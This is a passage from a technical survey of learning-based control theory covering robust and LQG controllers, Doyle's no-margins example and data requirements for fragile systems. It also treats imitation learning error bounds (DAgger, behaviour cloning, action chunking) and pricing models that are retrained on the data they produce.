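where ε_A and ε_B are the limits on the two errors and ‖K‖ is the size of the best controller's reaction. S is the largest factor by which the best loop amplifies an oscillating disturbance. The guarantee holds as long as the right-hand side is at most 1, which means that the cost at most doubles.

In the one-number example, ‖K‖ is about 20 and S is about 1, so the guarantee covers errors in b of up to 1%. This is a fifth of the true limit for certainty equivalence, but about 100,000 times the limit in the theorem of Mania and colleagues. The drawback is that the bound on the excess cost falls only in proportion to the error. Estimation error typically shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so a hundred times more data reduces this bound by a factor of 10 and the bound for certainty equivalence by a factor of 100.

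Dean and colleagues compared the two approaches on a simulated system with three state variables, which grows by about 2% per step without control. They repeated the data collection and controller design 100 times. With data from 60 short runs, certainty equivalence produced a stable loop in only about 80 of the 100 repetitions. When it did, it often performed better than the robust controllers. But the user got no warning when it failed, whereas the robust method returns no controller if the uncertainty is too large.

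The failures probably come from too little correction, unlike the overcorrection in the first example. This experiment penalizes actions 1,000 times as heavily as deviations of the same size, so the best controller uses the smallest actions it can. Take a single state with a = 1.01, b = 1 and the same penalties. The correct design removes about 4% of the deviation per step, which outweighs the system's own 1% growth, so the loop is stable. If the estimate of a is 0.95, deviations in the model shrink without control, and the design removes only 0.9% per step. The real deviation then grows by 0.1% per step without limit.

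Dean and colleagues also tested a compromise that required stability for every system within the error limits but otherwise minimised the cost as if the estimates were true. Its cost was nearly ten times closer to the optimum than that of the full robust design. Mania and colleagues explain this improvement by noting that once the errors are small, the stability requirement no longer restricts anything and the method becomes certainty equivalence. Dean and colleagues have no proof of how much data the compromise needs.

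Their analysis also shows a trade-off between ease of control and ease of estimation. Unstable systems are hard to control, but they respond so strongly to test inputs that their parameters are easy to estimate. Estimation is hard in very stable systems, which are easy to control, because the response soon becomes too small to distinguish from the noise.

### Controllers that cannot see the whole state

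So far the controller has measured every state variable. In the linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) problem, it receives only some combination of them, with measurement noise. In the optimal solution, a Kalman filter predicts the state with the model and corrects its prediction after every measurement, and the LQR controller acts on the filter's estimate.

Engineers describe the robustness of a loop partly by its gain margin, the range of factors by which an actuator can be stronger or weaker than the model assumes before the loop becomes unstable. In the example with a = 20, the range is 0.95 to 1.05. LQR controllers that measure the whole state and act continuously have a much wider margin. They tolerate any increase in actuator strength and at least a 50% reduction, as Postlethwaite (2000) summarises in an email. For controllers that act at intervals, the margins approach these values as the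 intervals get shorter.

Does the guarantee survive when a Kalman filter supplies the state? The abstract of Doyle (1978), *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, consists of three words: "There are none." Doyle's proof is a system with two state variables, one sensor and one actuator. Let m be the true strength of the actuator divided by its assumed strength. The loop can be stable only if

m < 1 + 1/(df), with d = 2 + √(4 + σ) and f = 2 + √(4 + q)

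Here σ is the intensity of the random disturbances and q is the weight on deviations relative to actions. With σ = q = 1, both d and f are about 4.24, so an actuator 6% stronger than assumed makes the loop unstable. Increasing σ or q can bring the limit arbitrarily close to 1. In *doyle counterexample*, the calculated limit is 1.0000002 when σ is 10¹².

Part of the problem is that the filter relies on the model to predict the effect of each action. If the actuator is stronger than the model assumes, the filter treats the extra movement as a random disturbance, and the controller then reacts to a state that its previous action partly caused. A large q makes the controller react strongly, and a large σ makes the filter follow every measurement closely. Doyle notes that engineers had often used both settings to try to make a design less sensitive. The problem can also occur in systems that are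 stable to begin with, where deviations would fade without any control.

The fragility in Doyle's example comes from the controller's design, not from the system. The same calculations include a PID controller, the standard industrial type, which reacts to the measured deviation, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. It tolerates actuators of any strength from a third of the assumed value upwards. An LQG controller is optimal for the assumed model, but the optimisation does not account for errors in that model.

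This is consistent with the proof by Mania and colleagues that the ε² law holds for LQG too, because their proof requires ε to be below a threshold that depends on the system and can be arbitrarily small. Once the error is small enough for a given system, the excess cost falls with the square of the error, but no single error level is safe for every system.

### How much data a fragile system needs

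A fragile system needs a more accurate model, and accuracy takes data. Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, calculate how much. They consider any method that turns N recorded runs of a system into a linear controller, and they prove that once N is large enough, its average excess cost must be at least

¼ × tr(H F⁻¹) / N

for some system very close to the one in question. (Without the words "very close to", a method could win by ignoring the data and always returning the right controller for one particular system.) With a single unknown parameter, the expression is simply H/(4FN).

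H measures how sharply the cost on the true system curves upwards as the parameters used to design the controller move away from the true ones. F is the Fisher information, which measures how much a single recorded run reveals about the parameters. The formula follows because an estimation error of size δ raises the cost by about ½Hδ², and no unbiased estimate from N runs can have an average squared error below 1/(FN).

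For the one-number system with a = 20, H is 2a², or 800. If a is known and each observation uses a random test input with the same variance as the noise, F is 1. Certainty equivalence then has an average excess cost of about 400/N, so it needs 40,000 observations to come within 1% of the optimum. Test inputs with ten times the amplitude raise F to 100 and reduce the number of observations needed to 400.

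F can also be zero. Suppose all the recordings come from a controller that always plays u = −19.5x. These recordings show only that the deviation halves at each step, apart from noise. A system with a = 2.45 and b = 0.1 would produce the same recordings. The controller designed for that system, u = −24.5x, would multiply every deviation in the real system by −4.5 per step. A little random variation in the actions would help distinguish the two systems, but more recordings of the same kind would not.

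With large N, certainty equivalence achieves ½ × tr(H F⁻¹)/N, which is twice the lower bound. Another algorithm could therefore reduce the data requirement by at most about half. This limit also applies to policies that use several past observations to make up for information missing from the current one, a common practice in reinforcement learning. Engineers can still reduce the requirement by choosing more informative test inputs or building a system that is easier to control.

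Lee and colleagues apply the bound to a system modelled on Doyle's. Its two state variables each double at every step, the sensor measures one of them, and the unknown parameter is the strength of the actuator. A number σ sets both the noise in the sensor and the cost of actions. As σ approaches zero,

H ≈ 2048 σ^(−3/2)

while F, for a fixed controller that collects the data, approaches a constant. Reducing σ by a factor of 100 therefore makes the system about 1,000 times as sensitive and multiplies the required data by 1,000. Oddly, a better sensor makes the learning problem harder. The cost under perfect knowledge hardly changes, so it gives no hint of the difficulty.

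The exponent −3/2 comes from two linked processes that both decay slowly. When σ is small, each step multiplies errors in the filter's estimate by 1 − √σ, which is 0.99 at σ = 0.0001. Deviations under the controller shrink at the same rate. One such process alone would make H grow as σ^(−1/2). But an error in the assumed actuator strength disturbs the filter, and the filter's error then keeps disturbing the controller. The combined effect after t steps is proportional to t × 0.99^t, which rises for about 100 steps to 37 times its initial size, then falls. Summing the squares of these effects over time makes H grow as σ^(−3/2).

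Lee and colleagues call the example contrived, but they find the same growth, with a much smaller constant (2.53 instead of 2048), in a system that is stable without control. In their numerical results, H grows only as σ^(−1/2) when the controller measures the whole state. A known remedy is to design the filter for more noise than there is. This makes the loop less fragile but prevents it from reaching the optimum, even with unlimited data.

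In another example, the output first moves in the wrong direction after an action, as when a cyclist steers briefly left to turn right. The state becomes harder to observe as a parameter ξ approaches zero. The information F then grows as ξ^(−3), but the sensitivity H grows at least as fast as ξ^(−7), so the learner needs more data. In a third example, doubling a sensor parameter that is already large doubles H and divides F by four, so the learner needs eight times as much data.

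Robust methods are also subject to the lower bound, though they can guard against the worst outcomes. There are also bounds on how much data they need for partly observed systems, and *Sample Complexity of the Robust LQG Regulator with Coprime Factors Uncertainty* (2021) covers unstable ones.

### When the model has the wrong form

The results on data so far do not account for misspecification. Lee and colleagues point out that the error it leaves may be in a direction to which the cost is very sensitive.

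In their example, the actuator affects both state variables. The engineers estimate one effect from data but fix the other at 1 + ε when its true value is 1. With enough data, the only remaining error is ε. The excess cost is then proportional to ε²H, with the same H as in the no-margins example, and it doesn't shrink as N grows. At σ = 0.0001, H is about two billion, so ε would have to be around 0.002% to keep ε²H near 1. Physical constants in engineering models are rarely that accurate, so for a fragile system, a modest error in an assumption can matter more than a shortage of data.

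Misspecification also affects the choice between predicting one step at a time and predicting many steps at once. Asadi, Kim and colleagues had assumed that a direct fifty-step model could be as accurate as a one-step model. Somalwar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control*, work out for stable linear systems when it pays to train one. They compare three methods:

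- a one-step model, which produces long forecasts by rollout;
- a direct multi-step model, with separate parameters for every number of steps ahead;
- a one-step model trained to make its whole rollout accurate.

If the model's input includes the full state and data are plentiful, the ordinary one-step model has the lowest error, followed by the model trained on rollouts and then the direct model. Suppose x′ = ax plus noise, and the task is to predict five steps ahead. By the error formulas, when a = 0.5, the part of the squared error that comes from limited data is about 23 times as large for the direct model as for the one-step model applied five times. When a = 0.9, it is 1.3 times as large.

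The rollout does well because it uses the fact that every step follows the same rule. At a = 0.5, only 3% of today's deviation remains after five steps, and the direct model must be estimated from this small remainder amid five steps' worth of noise. The one-step model estimates 0.5 quite accurately and raises it to the fifth power. Because deviations decay in this system, most of the model's error decays too, so compounding is no reason to avoid rollouts in such a case.

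The order reverses when the latest measurement doesn't capture the full state but the model treats it as if it did. For example, suppose a system has a visible number p and a hidden number q. At each step, p becomes 0.9p + q and q becomes 0.9q, plus noise, and the sensor measures only p, with further noise. Successive readings are very similar because q moves p in the same direction for many steps. The best one-step prediction from a single reading is therefore about 0.99 times that reading, even though the system's spectral radius is 0.9. After a 50-step rollout, the model still predicts 60% of the original reading, although almost nothing of the original state remains.

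A direct model learns the average relationship between today's reading and each later one separately, so a misleading one-step rule doesn't spoil its long forecasts. With unlimited data it can't do worse than the other two, because it can produce any forecast that a rollout can produce from the same reading. Somalwar and colleagues proved this for linear systems and found both orderings again in simulations of a simple nonlinear system. Their models use only the latest reading, however. A model that kept a suitable summary of past readings, as a Kalman filter does, could have the right form, which would remove the reason for the reversal.

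A model with lower forecast error doesn't always give better control. Somalwar and colleagues used each model to plan 20 steps ahead, apply the first action and plan again. They prove that, with full observation, the ordinary one-step model's control cost approaches the optimum at least as fast as the rollout-trained model's, apart from a term that becomes negligible for long planning horizons. In a simulation, the direct model also gave better control than the rollout-trained model, although its forecasts were worse.

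With a hidden state, the choice of model determined whether the loop was stable. In one experiment, p became 0.75p + q at each step and q became 0.75q, plus noise. Somalwar and colleagues trained models on 2,500 simulated datasets of up to 3,000 observations and calculated the average spectral radius of the resulting loops. Only the direct model gave a stable loop, and more data did not stabilize the loops from either kind of one-step model. This system is stable without control, so the controllers built on one-step models were worse than no controller.

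Suppose, for example, that the controller sets the action to −k times the reading, and that the action changes q. The action then affects p only one step later, when the reading that prompted it is out of date. The spectral radius of the loop is √(0.75² + k), which exceeds 1 when k is above about 0.44. A model that exaggerates how long deviations last makes strong corrections look worthwhile, but here they arrive late and overshoot.

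Somalwar and colleagues suggest two reasons why direct models do better here. These models forecast more accurately, so the resulting controller is closer to one that works. Training on long forecasts also puts more weight on the deviations that fade most slowly, which determine whether a loop is stable. They support this explanation with numerical examples but do not establish which systems it holds for.

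## Theory: imitation learning

A cloned policy's mistakes feed back even though it contains no dynamics model that could be wrong, because a wrong action leads to a new state, which becomes the policy's next input.

In the one-number system x′ = ax + bu, suppose the expert plays u = −kx and an imitator has learned k + e instead of k. The imitator's loop then multiplies the deviation by a − bk − be at every step. With a = k = 20 and b = 1, the loop becomes unstable once e exceeds 1, which is 5% of k. An engineer who knows a but misjudges b faces the same limit.

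On-expert error is the imitator's error on states that the expert visits, and engineers can measure it on held-out recordings. Execution error is how far the imitator's behaviour or cost departs from the expert's when the imitator itself acts. Theorists have tried to bound execution error in terms of on-expert error. Depending on the assumptions, they find that the ratio of execution error to on-expert error grows with the horizon, doesn't grow with it, or grows exponentially with it.

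### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that small imitation errors can compound, with a bound that grows with the square of the horizon. Suppose a task lasts H steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the imitator chooses a different action from the expert in a share ε of the states the expert visits. Then

imitator's cost ≤ expert's cost + H²ε

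Until its first mistake, the imitator acts exactly as the expert would. The probability that the first mistake happens at step t is therefore at most ε(t), the imitator's error rate at that step on the expert's states. Afterwards the imitator may be in states that the recordings never show, and it can lose 1 at each remaining step, or at most H in total. The error rates of all the steps add up to Hε, so the expected loss is at most H × Hε.

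If an imitator has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step of a 100-step task and never repairs one, the chance that it is still on track after t steps is 0.99^t, which falls to 37% by the end. The expected number of lost steps is 100 − (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99^100), or about 37. If the imitator repairs every mistake immediately, it loses only 100 × 0.01 = 1 step on average. The bound gives 100, because an average error rate of 1% could also mean that the imitator always goes wrong at the first step and never afterwards.

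A longer horizon increases the loss much more when mistakes are permanent. An imitator that never repairs its mistakes loses about 0.5 steps over 10 steps, and about 70 times as much over 100. If it repaired each mistake immediately, the loss would rise only tenfold.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen that lies between these extremes. A program learns to predict each symbol of a sequence from the correct previous symbol, but in use it must rely on its own previous prediction. If its error rate is 1% when it is given the correct previous symbol, it gets about 29 of 100 symbols wrong in use. One would expect this result if there are two possible symbols and each slip reverses all later predictions until another slip switches them back.

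### Recoverability and DAgger

The harm a mistake does depends on whether it can still be corrected. Let u be the largest amount by which a single wrong action can raise the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. On a wide, empty road, u may be 2, because the expert needs a couple of steps to return to the lane. On a cliff road, u can be as large as the number of steps left. A problem is called recoverable when u is small.

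Ross and colleagues prove that

imitator's cost ≤ expert's cost + uHε

where ε is now the error rate on the states that the imitator itself visits. The proof lets the imitator act for the first t steps and the expert for the rest. Handing one more step to the imitator changes the cost only if the two would choose different actions there, and then by at most u. Going from a run by the expert alone to a run by the imitator alone takes H such changes, which raise the expected cost by uε each on average. With H = 100, ε = 1% and u = 2, the imitator loses at most 2. With u = 100, the bound is no better than the quadratic one.

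Behaviour cloning doesn't control this ε, because its data come from the expert's states. DAgger addresses this by training in rounds. The first round uses ordinary demonstrations. Each later round runs the current policy, asks the expert what to do in the states it reached, and retrains on all the data so far. In these later rounds, engineers may let the expert take over at random steps, often at first and rarely later, so that a poor early policy doesn't fill the data with irrelevant states. After the last round, they keep the policy that performs best in validation.

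Each round tests a policy on states that it reached itself, and retraining on the whole collection selects the policy that would have done best on all the tests so far. For suitable loss functions, online learning theory shows that policies chosen this way do almost as well on average as the best single policy picked in hindsight, whose error rate is ε*. At least one policy in the series must do as well as the average, so its cost exceeds the expert's by at most uHε* plus a constant. Reaching this bound takes about uH rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors.

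The guarantee is weak if ε* is large, for example because the policy lacks a sensor that the expert relies on. It also requires an expert who can label new states on request, which is often expensive or impossible. (The same loop can correct a dynamics model, with the real system supplying the right answers.)

### Counting runs instead of steps

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that in many cases cloning from recordings is not inherently worse than DAgger, although for many years the quadratic bound had seemed to imply that it was.

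Two imitators can have the same 1% error rate per step but lose very different amounts of reward. Suppose each run lasts 100 steps. An imitator that errs at every step in 1% of the runs and is perfect in the others loses at most 1% of the reward. One that errs at a random 1% of steps across all runs can lose 37%, but its errors are far easier to detect. It has only a 0.004% chance of agreeing with the expert throughout ten demonstrations, compared with 90% for the first imitator. A learner that fits its demonstrations closely will therefore soon reject policies with scattered errors, which are the more harmful kind, and longer demonstrations help it do so.

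Foster and colleagues turn this into a proof by judging whole runs. Let the expert act, and ask in every state what the imitator would do. The departure probability is the chance that they disagree at least once during the run. If they never disagree, the imitator earns the same reward as the expert, so

lost reward ≤ R × departure probability

where R is the largest possible total reward. The departure probability is the same if the imitator acts and one asks the expert, because a run without any disagreement is the same run in both cases. The expert's recordings therefore provide evidence about the imitator's own runs, with no extra factor of H for the change of states.

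It remains to make the departure probability small. The training method for this is log loss, which is standard for language models. The policy assigns a probability to every possible action, and training minimises the sum of log(1/probability) over the actions that the expert chose. This is the same as choosing the policy under which the recorded runs are most probable. If the expert is deterministic and is one of M candidate policies, then with probability 1 − δ over n demonstrations,

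lost reward ≤ 8R × log(2M/δ)/n

With a million candidates, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 1%, the loss is at most about 1.5% of R, whether the task has ten steps or ten thousand.

The horizon returns if the reward or the number of things to learn grows with it. In the following table, m is the number of candidate rules for a single step, and constants are left out:

| | Same rule at every step | Separate rule for each step |
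|---|---|---|
| Total reward at most R | R log M / n | HR log m / n |
| Reward of up to 1 per step | H log M / n | H² log m / n |

When a policy uses the same parameters at every step, as nearly all neural network policies do, each step of a demonstration is another example of the same rule. If each step has its own rule, a longer demonstration adds more rules to learn but still gives only one example of each. The loss in the lower left cell grows with H only because the total reward does, so it remains a constant share of that reward.

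These rates also depend on realizability, the assumption that one of the candidate policies is exactly the expert's. If even the best candidate errs at a fixed rate per step, the bound for ordinary cloning again includes that rate multiplied by RH, and more data does not remove this term. If the expert acts partly at random, the loss in the worst case falls only as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many.

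DAgger cannot improve on the lower left cell in general. Foster and colleagues prove that for some problems, every learner's loss is at least proportional to H/n, even if the learner can query the expert and a single mistake adds at most 1 to the loss. DAgger can still help in particular cases. With separate rules for each step, it replaces R with u, the loss from a single mistake. In another example, the expert's first action follows a complicated random pattern, while the right second action is easy to learn. Cloning has to learn the complicated pattern, but DAgger can ignore it and learn how to continue from any first action.

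Mistakes by the expert can also make querying worthwhile. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies an expert who replaces the right action with a random one at a rate η. The learner's goal is to perform as well as the expert would without these slips. The paper proves that the number of recorded H-step demonstrations needed can grow like (1 − η)^(−H), even if the learner knows η and what the slips look like. If η = 5%, only 0.6% of 100-step demonstrations and 0.0035% of 200-step demonstrations contain no slip, so the recordings may rarely show the late stages of a faultless run. A learner that acts for itself can reach those stages and query the expert there, and the number of runs it needs grows no faster than H².

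### When an exact match is impossible

A program that chooses a word or a button can match the expert's choice exactly, but a learned steering angle will almost always be slightly off because it can take any value in a range. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, illustrate this with a smooth function on the interval from 0 to 1. A learner can estimate the function to within about 1/n from n exact samples, but in the worst case its chance of predicting the exact value at a new point is zero.

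With continuous actions it is therefore more natural to measure on-expert error as a distance between actions. Whether a small distance is harmless depends on stability. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, use the following definition. Take any two runs of a system, with different starting states and different actions. The system is exponentially incrementally stable if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ < 1 such that at every step t,

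gap(t) ≤ Cρ^(t−1) × gap(1) + C × [d(t−1) + ρd(t−2) + … + ρ^(t−2)d(1)]

where gap(t) is the distance between the two states and d(k) is the distance between the two actions at step k. Both the initial gap and the effect of every action difference fade exponentially. If C = 1 and ρ = 0.9, two runs that start together and whose actions always differ by 0.01 never get further apart than 0.1.

Errors can still compound, because the training error keeps the imitator's actions within 0.01 of the expert's only on the expert's states. Once the imitator has strayed from those states, it may react wrongly, and the difference in actions can then grow along with the gap between its state and the expert's.

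Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the imitator's own loop is stable, the execution error is at most C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) times the on-expert error, where L is the largest change in the imitator's action per unit of change in the state. With C = 1, L = 1 and ρ = 0.9, the factor is 30 for any horizon. A learner could restrict itself to policies with a stable loop if it knew the dynamics, but an imitator usually doesn't know them.

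### Two systems with the same demonstrations

Simchowitz and colleagues show how much damage this ignorance can do, even when the system is stable without control and the expert's loop is stable too. They construct two systems that produce identical demonstrations but require opposite corrections. In a version with convenient numbers, the state consists of p and q, and the controller can add any amount to each. Without control, the next state is:

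| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Next p | 1.2p + 0.3q | −0.95p + 0.3q |
| Next q | −0.3p + 0.6q | 0.6q |
| Expert adds to p | −1.2p − 0.3q | 0.95p − 0.3q |
| Expert adds to q | 0.3p | 0 |

Deviations in both systems fade without control. Under the expert's control, both systems behave identically, with p going to zero at once and q shrinking by 40% per step.

Now suppose every demonstration starts with p = 0. The expert then keeps p at zero by adding −0.3q to it, and the recordings from the two systems are identical. The recordings don't show how the expert would respond to a nonzero p.

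A smooth imitator that has learned these recordings adds ap − 0.3q to p, where the demonstrations do not determine a. Each step then multiplies a small deviation in p by 1.2 + a in system 1 and by −0.95 + a in system 2. System 1 is stable only if a is between −2.2 and −0.2, and system 2 only if a is between −0.05 and 1.95, so no value of a stabilizes both. The best compromise, a = −0.125, makes deviations grow by 7.5% per step in either system, or about 1,400-fold over 100 steps.

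Doing nothing would have been safe in system 1 because, although p would grow by 20% per step on its own, any growth in p lowers q, which pulls p back. By adding −0.3q, the imitator cancels this correction. The expert also cancels it but replaces it with a better correction, which does not appear in the recordings.

The error can grow only once the imitator has deviated in p. The full construction causes this first deviation by starting half of the runs in another region, where the right first action is a complicated smooth function of the state. The expert's action brings p exactly to zero, but the imitator has learned the function only approximately, so its action leaves p slightly off zero, and the deviation then grows.

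The theorem says that in at least one of the possible systems, the execution error is at least of the order of

1.05^H × on-expert error

until it reaches a cap that depends on how smooth the policy is. The factor is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. If on-expert error falls in proportion to 1/n, every 100 extra steps therefore require 130 times as many demonstrations for the same guarantee. The imitator could avoid the growth by departing from the expert on the demonstrated states, but this causes an error that more data does not reduce.

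The result holds for every method that learns only from the expert's runs, including methods that first infer the expert's goals and methods that know the cost function. It assumes that the final policy is smooth and depends only on the current state. The policy may add random noise, but the noise must have the same distribution in every state.

This doesn't contradict the horizon-free bound of Foster and colleagues, because the two results measure on-expert error differently. An imitator whose steering is always off by 0.0001 degrees disagrees with the expert at every step. Its departure probability is therefore 1, and the horizon-free bound holds even if it loses the entire reward. Measured by distance, its error is tiny, but that doesn't prevent the error from growing exponentially. A low departure probability would, but learners generally can't achieve one when actions are continuous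 and the expert is deterministic.

Rounding all actions to a grid makes exact matches possible again, but the rounding error replaces the learning error and can also grow exponentially. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) is an attempt to use such a grid while keeping the rounding error under control.

### Ways out, and a case without one

The restriction on the form of the policy turns out to matter. Simchowitz and colleagues explain this with a one-number system, x′ = gx + u or x′ = −gx + u, where the learner knows g but not the sign. Suppose g = 1.2. Near zero, a smooth policy is approximately u = kx, which multiplies deviations by k + 1.2 or k − 1.2. Whatever k is, one of these is larger than 1 in size. Less conventional policies can avoid the problem:

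- **Alternating.** The policy plays −1.2x at one step and 1.2x at the next. One of these sends x to zero. The other makes the deviation 2.4 times as large, but only once.
- **Remembering.** The policy works out the sign from how the state responded to its first action, and then applies the right correction.
- **Tossing a coin.** The policy picks −1.2x or 1.2x at random. After ten steps, only about one run in 1,000 is still off target, although its deviation has grown 6,300-fold.
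- **Switching by size.** The policy divides deviations into bands by size and uses opposite signs in neighbouring bands. The wrong sign soon pushes x into the next band, where the sign is right. The policy depends only on the current state, but it is not smooth near zero.

Simchowitz and colleagues see a parallel to popular methods in robotics. Action chunking makes a policy depend on more than the current state, and a diffusion policy, which draws its actions from a learned distribution, can vary its randomness from state to state. The usual argument for diffusion policies is that human demonstrators solve the same task in several ways, but these examples suggest that such policies may help even when the expert is perfectly consistent. Randomness doesn't fully solve the problem, though. A further theorem shows that, for a broad class of smooth random policies, errors either grow exponentially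 or shrink more slowly than the on-expert error as data accumulate.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the system may be unstable without control, the execution error can be on the order of 2^H times the on-expert error, again up to a cap. This holds for every learning algorithm that uses only the expert's runs, and for every kind of policy, including random ones and ones with memory. An on-expert error of one in a million could reach the cap after about 20 steps. The proof requires a system with many state variables, at least 43 for a horizon of 100. With only one variable, tricks like those above can still work, presumably because there are few possible corrections to try.

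The learner needs different data. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove a positive result for demonstrations spread out enough that the states at each step after the first have a smooth probability density in every direction. If the expert's loop is stable, the policies are smooth and the on-expert error is small enough, the execution error of plain behaviour cloning grows only in proportion to H, apart from a term for states near the edge of the data. This holds even if the system itself is unstable. In the two-system example, spread-out data would include nonzero values of p, so the recordings would show which correction the expert uses.

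Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated their difficult stable system. They measured how far each policy let the state stray in the direction that the expert keeps at zero. Plain behaviour cloning performed badly, and its deviations grew during training even as its error on held-out expert data fell. A diffusion policy did better, and executing its actions in chunks of four or eight improved it further. In long runs, however, taking no action and acting at random both beat every learned policy. Both caused larger deviations at first, but these didn't accumulate because the system is stable. The system was built to defeat imitation, so the result shows only that such failures are possible.

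### Committing to a plan

Zhang and colleagues prove that action chunking prevents errors from compounding in systems that are stable without control. Their policies plan each chunk by simulating how the system will respond to each action. The plan must be stable in this simulated system, which needn't resemble the real one. If the chunks are long enough, the real feedback loop is also stable, and the execution error is at most a constant times the on-expert error, regardless of the horizon. Both errors are squared distances here, and the on-expert error covers all the actions in each chunk.

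A simple case shows why length matters. Suppose C = 1 and ρ = 0.9 for both the real and the imagined system, and the policy's action changes by at most one unit per unit of change in the state. Consider two runs that are a distance d apart when a chunk of ℓ steps begins. The difference between their planned actions is at most d at first and shrinks by 10% per step, because the imagined runs converge. The real system also shrinks the effect of each difference once it has occurred. After the chunk, the gap is at most

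0.9^ℓ × (1 + ℓ/0.9) × d

For a single step this is 1.9d, so the gap may nearly double each time the policy reacts. For 40 steps it is 0.67d, so the gap shrinks from chunk to chunk. In this example, the guarantee holds for chunks of 35 steps or more, although shorter chunks may work in practice. The required length grows only with the logarithm of C and of the policy's sensitivity.

Predicting a chunk helps only if the policy also carries it out. If the policy plans 40 actions but replans after the first, it again reacts to every new state, and the exponential lower bound applies. In the two-system example, a fixed plan cannot keep cancelling the natural correction as p drifts, so the system's own stability has time to correct the drift. There may be other ways to get this benefit. According to *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026), a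 policy that predicts each action from an earlier state reduces compounding as much as chunking does.

Robot arms often meet the stability condition because the policy only chooses target positions, and a fast inner controller moves the arm towards them. The controller typically applies a force that depends on the remaining distance and its rate of change. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (Seo, 2026) derives a bound on the failure rate that is lowest when the controller's settings are soft and heavily damped, and highest when they are stiff and lightly damped. Comparing settings by the policy's validation error alone can therefore give the wrong ranking. Without an inner controller, a robot may be unstable, and long chunks can worsen the instability.

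### Disturbing the expert

For systems that may be unstable, Zhang and colleagues change the demonstrations instead. While the expert performs the task, they add a small random disturbance to each action before it reaches the system. They record the action that the expert intended, so the recordings show how the expert recovers. The training set also includes undisturbed demonstrations. If half the runs are of each kind, the expert's loop is stable, and the dynamics and policies are smooth, then

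execution error ≤ constant × (H/σ²) × on-expert error

where σ is the size of the disturbance and the on-expert error is an average over both kinds of run. The growth with H is linear instead of exponential. This is compatible with the impossibility result for unstable systems, which covers only data from an undisturbed expert.

The disturbances don't have to push the system in every direction. They enter through the actions, as the imitator's mistakes do, so the disturbed runs spread out most in the directions where mistakes would grow fastest. The data therefore include the expert's corrections where the imitator needs them. If the disturbances hardly move the state in some direction, the imitator's mistakes won't move it far in that direction either.

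Recording the disturbed action instead of the intended one would add noise to the actions the policy has to learn. The undisturbed runs matter because, in a nonlinear system, disturbances that average zero can still shift the average path. If a disturbance z moves the state by z², disturbances of +0.1 and −0.1 both move it by 0.01 in the same direction. A policy trained only on disturbed runs may then never learn exactly what to do on the normal path. Zhang and colleagues prove that this can leave a squared error of the order of σ⁴ that more data is very unlikely to remove.

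If the training set contained only disturbed runs, σ would have to be tiny to limit this shift, which would make the factor 1/σ² very large. Including normal runs allows a larger σ. Doubling σ cuts the bound to a quarter for the same on-expert error, up to a limit that depends on how sharply the dynamics and policies curve. Under further assumptions about how the learning errors are distributed, the dependence on H and σ fades as the on-expert error becomes small, so a moderate number of disturbed runs may be enough.

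Unlike DAgger, this method collects all its data before training and never has to run a partly trained policy. The theory does not cover experts whose actions change abruptly between nearby states, as happens with some planning-based controllers. Random disturbances may also be unacceptable in delicate manipulation. Zhang and colleagues leave open how much benefit further rounds of expert feedback would add.

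## Theory: models retrained on the data they produce

Most of the models and policies discussed so far stayed fixed while they were in use. But engineers often retrain a model on new data that depend on what people did because of the old model. This feedback loop is slower than the one around a single action, but errors can also fade or grow in it.

### A seller with the wrong slope

Suppose a seller's product costs nothing to make, and customers buy a − bp units at price p. The best price is a/(2b). The seller wrongly believes that the slope is 0.9b and never questions this, but learns the intercept from sales. When average sales are a − bp, the seller infers an intercept of a − 0.1bp and then charges the price that would be best if this were true:

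next price = (a − 0.1bp)/(1.8b)

With a = 100, b = 1 and a first price of 40, the next prices are 53.33, 52.59 and 52.63. In general, the price settles at a/(1.9b), about 5% above the optimum, and profit is less than 0.3% below its maximum.

The error does little harm for two reasons. Each round multiplies the gap between the current price and the final one by −1/18, so the loop settles almost at once. Profit is nearly flat around the best price, so a small pricing error loses profit only in proportion to the square of the error, as with certainty equivalence in linear control.

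However, the seller will never notice the mistake, because at the final price the model predicts sales of 47.37 units, which is exactly what the seller observes. The seller would have to try a different price to discover that the slope is wrong.

When the error is much larger, the way the seller retrains also matters. If the assumed slope is 0.3b, each round multiplies the gap by −1.17, so the price swings more widely each round if the seller uses only the latest sales. If the seller instead averages the inferred intercept over all past periods, the price adjusts more slowly and settles at a/(1.3b), where profit is still 29% below its maximum.

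### Where retraining can settle

Esponda and Pouzo's review *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) starts from a result Berk proved in 1966 for data that do not depend on the learner's actions. A learner who applies Bayes' rule to a set of wrong models ends up believing only in those with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. If a coin is fair but the learner considers only 25%, 30%, 60% and 90% for the chance of heads, the learner becomes certain of 60%. If the only candidates are 25% and 75%, they fit equally well, and the learner swings forever between being nearly certain of one and nearly certain of the other.

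When a learner's actions shape its data, the best-fitting model depends on those actions. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define a resting point for this loop. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, everyone's behaviour is optimal given their beliefs, and their beliefs give weight only to the models that best fit the data this behaviour produces. The price a/(1.9b) is an example. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if behaviour converges, it converges to such an equilibrium.

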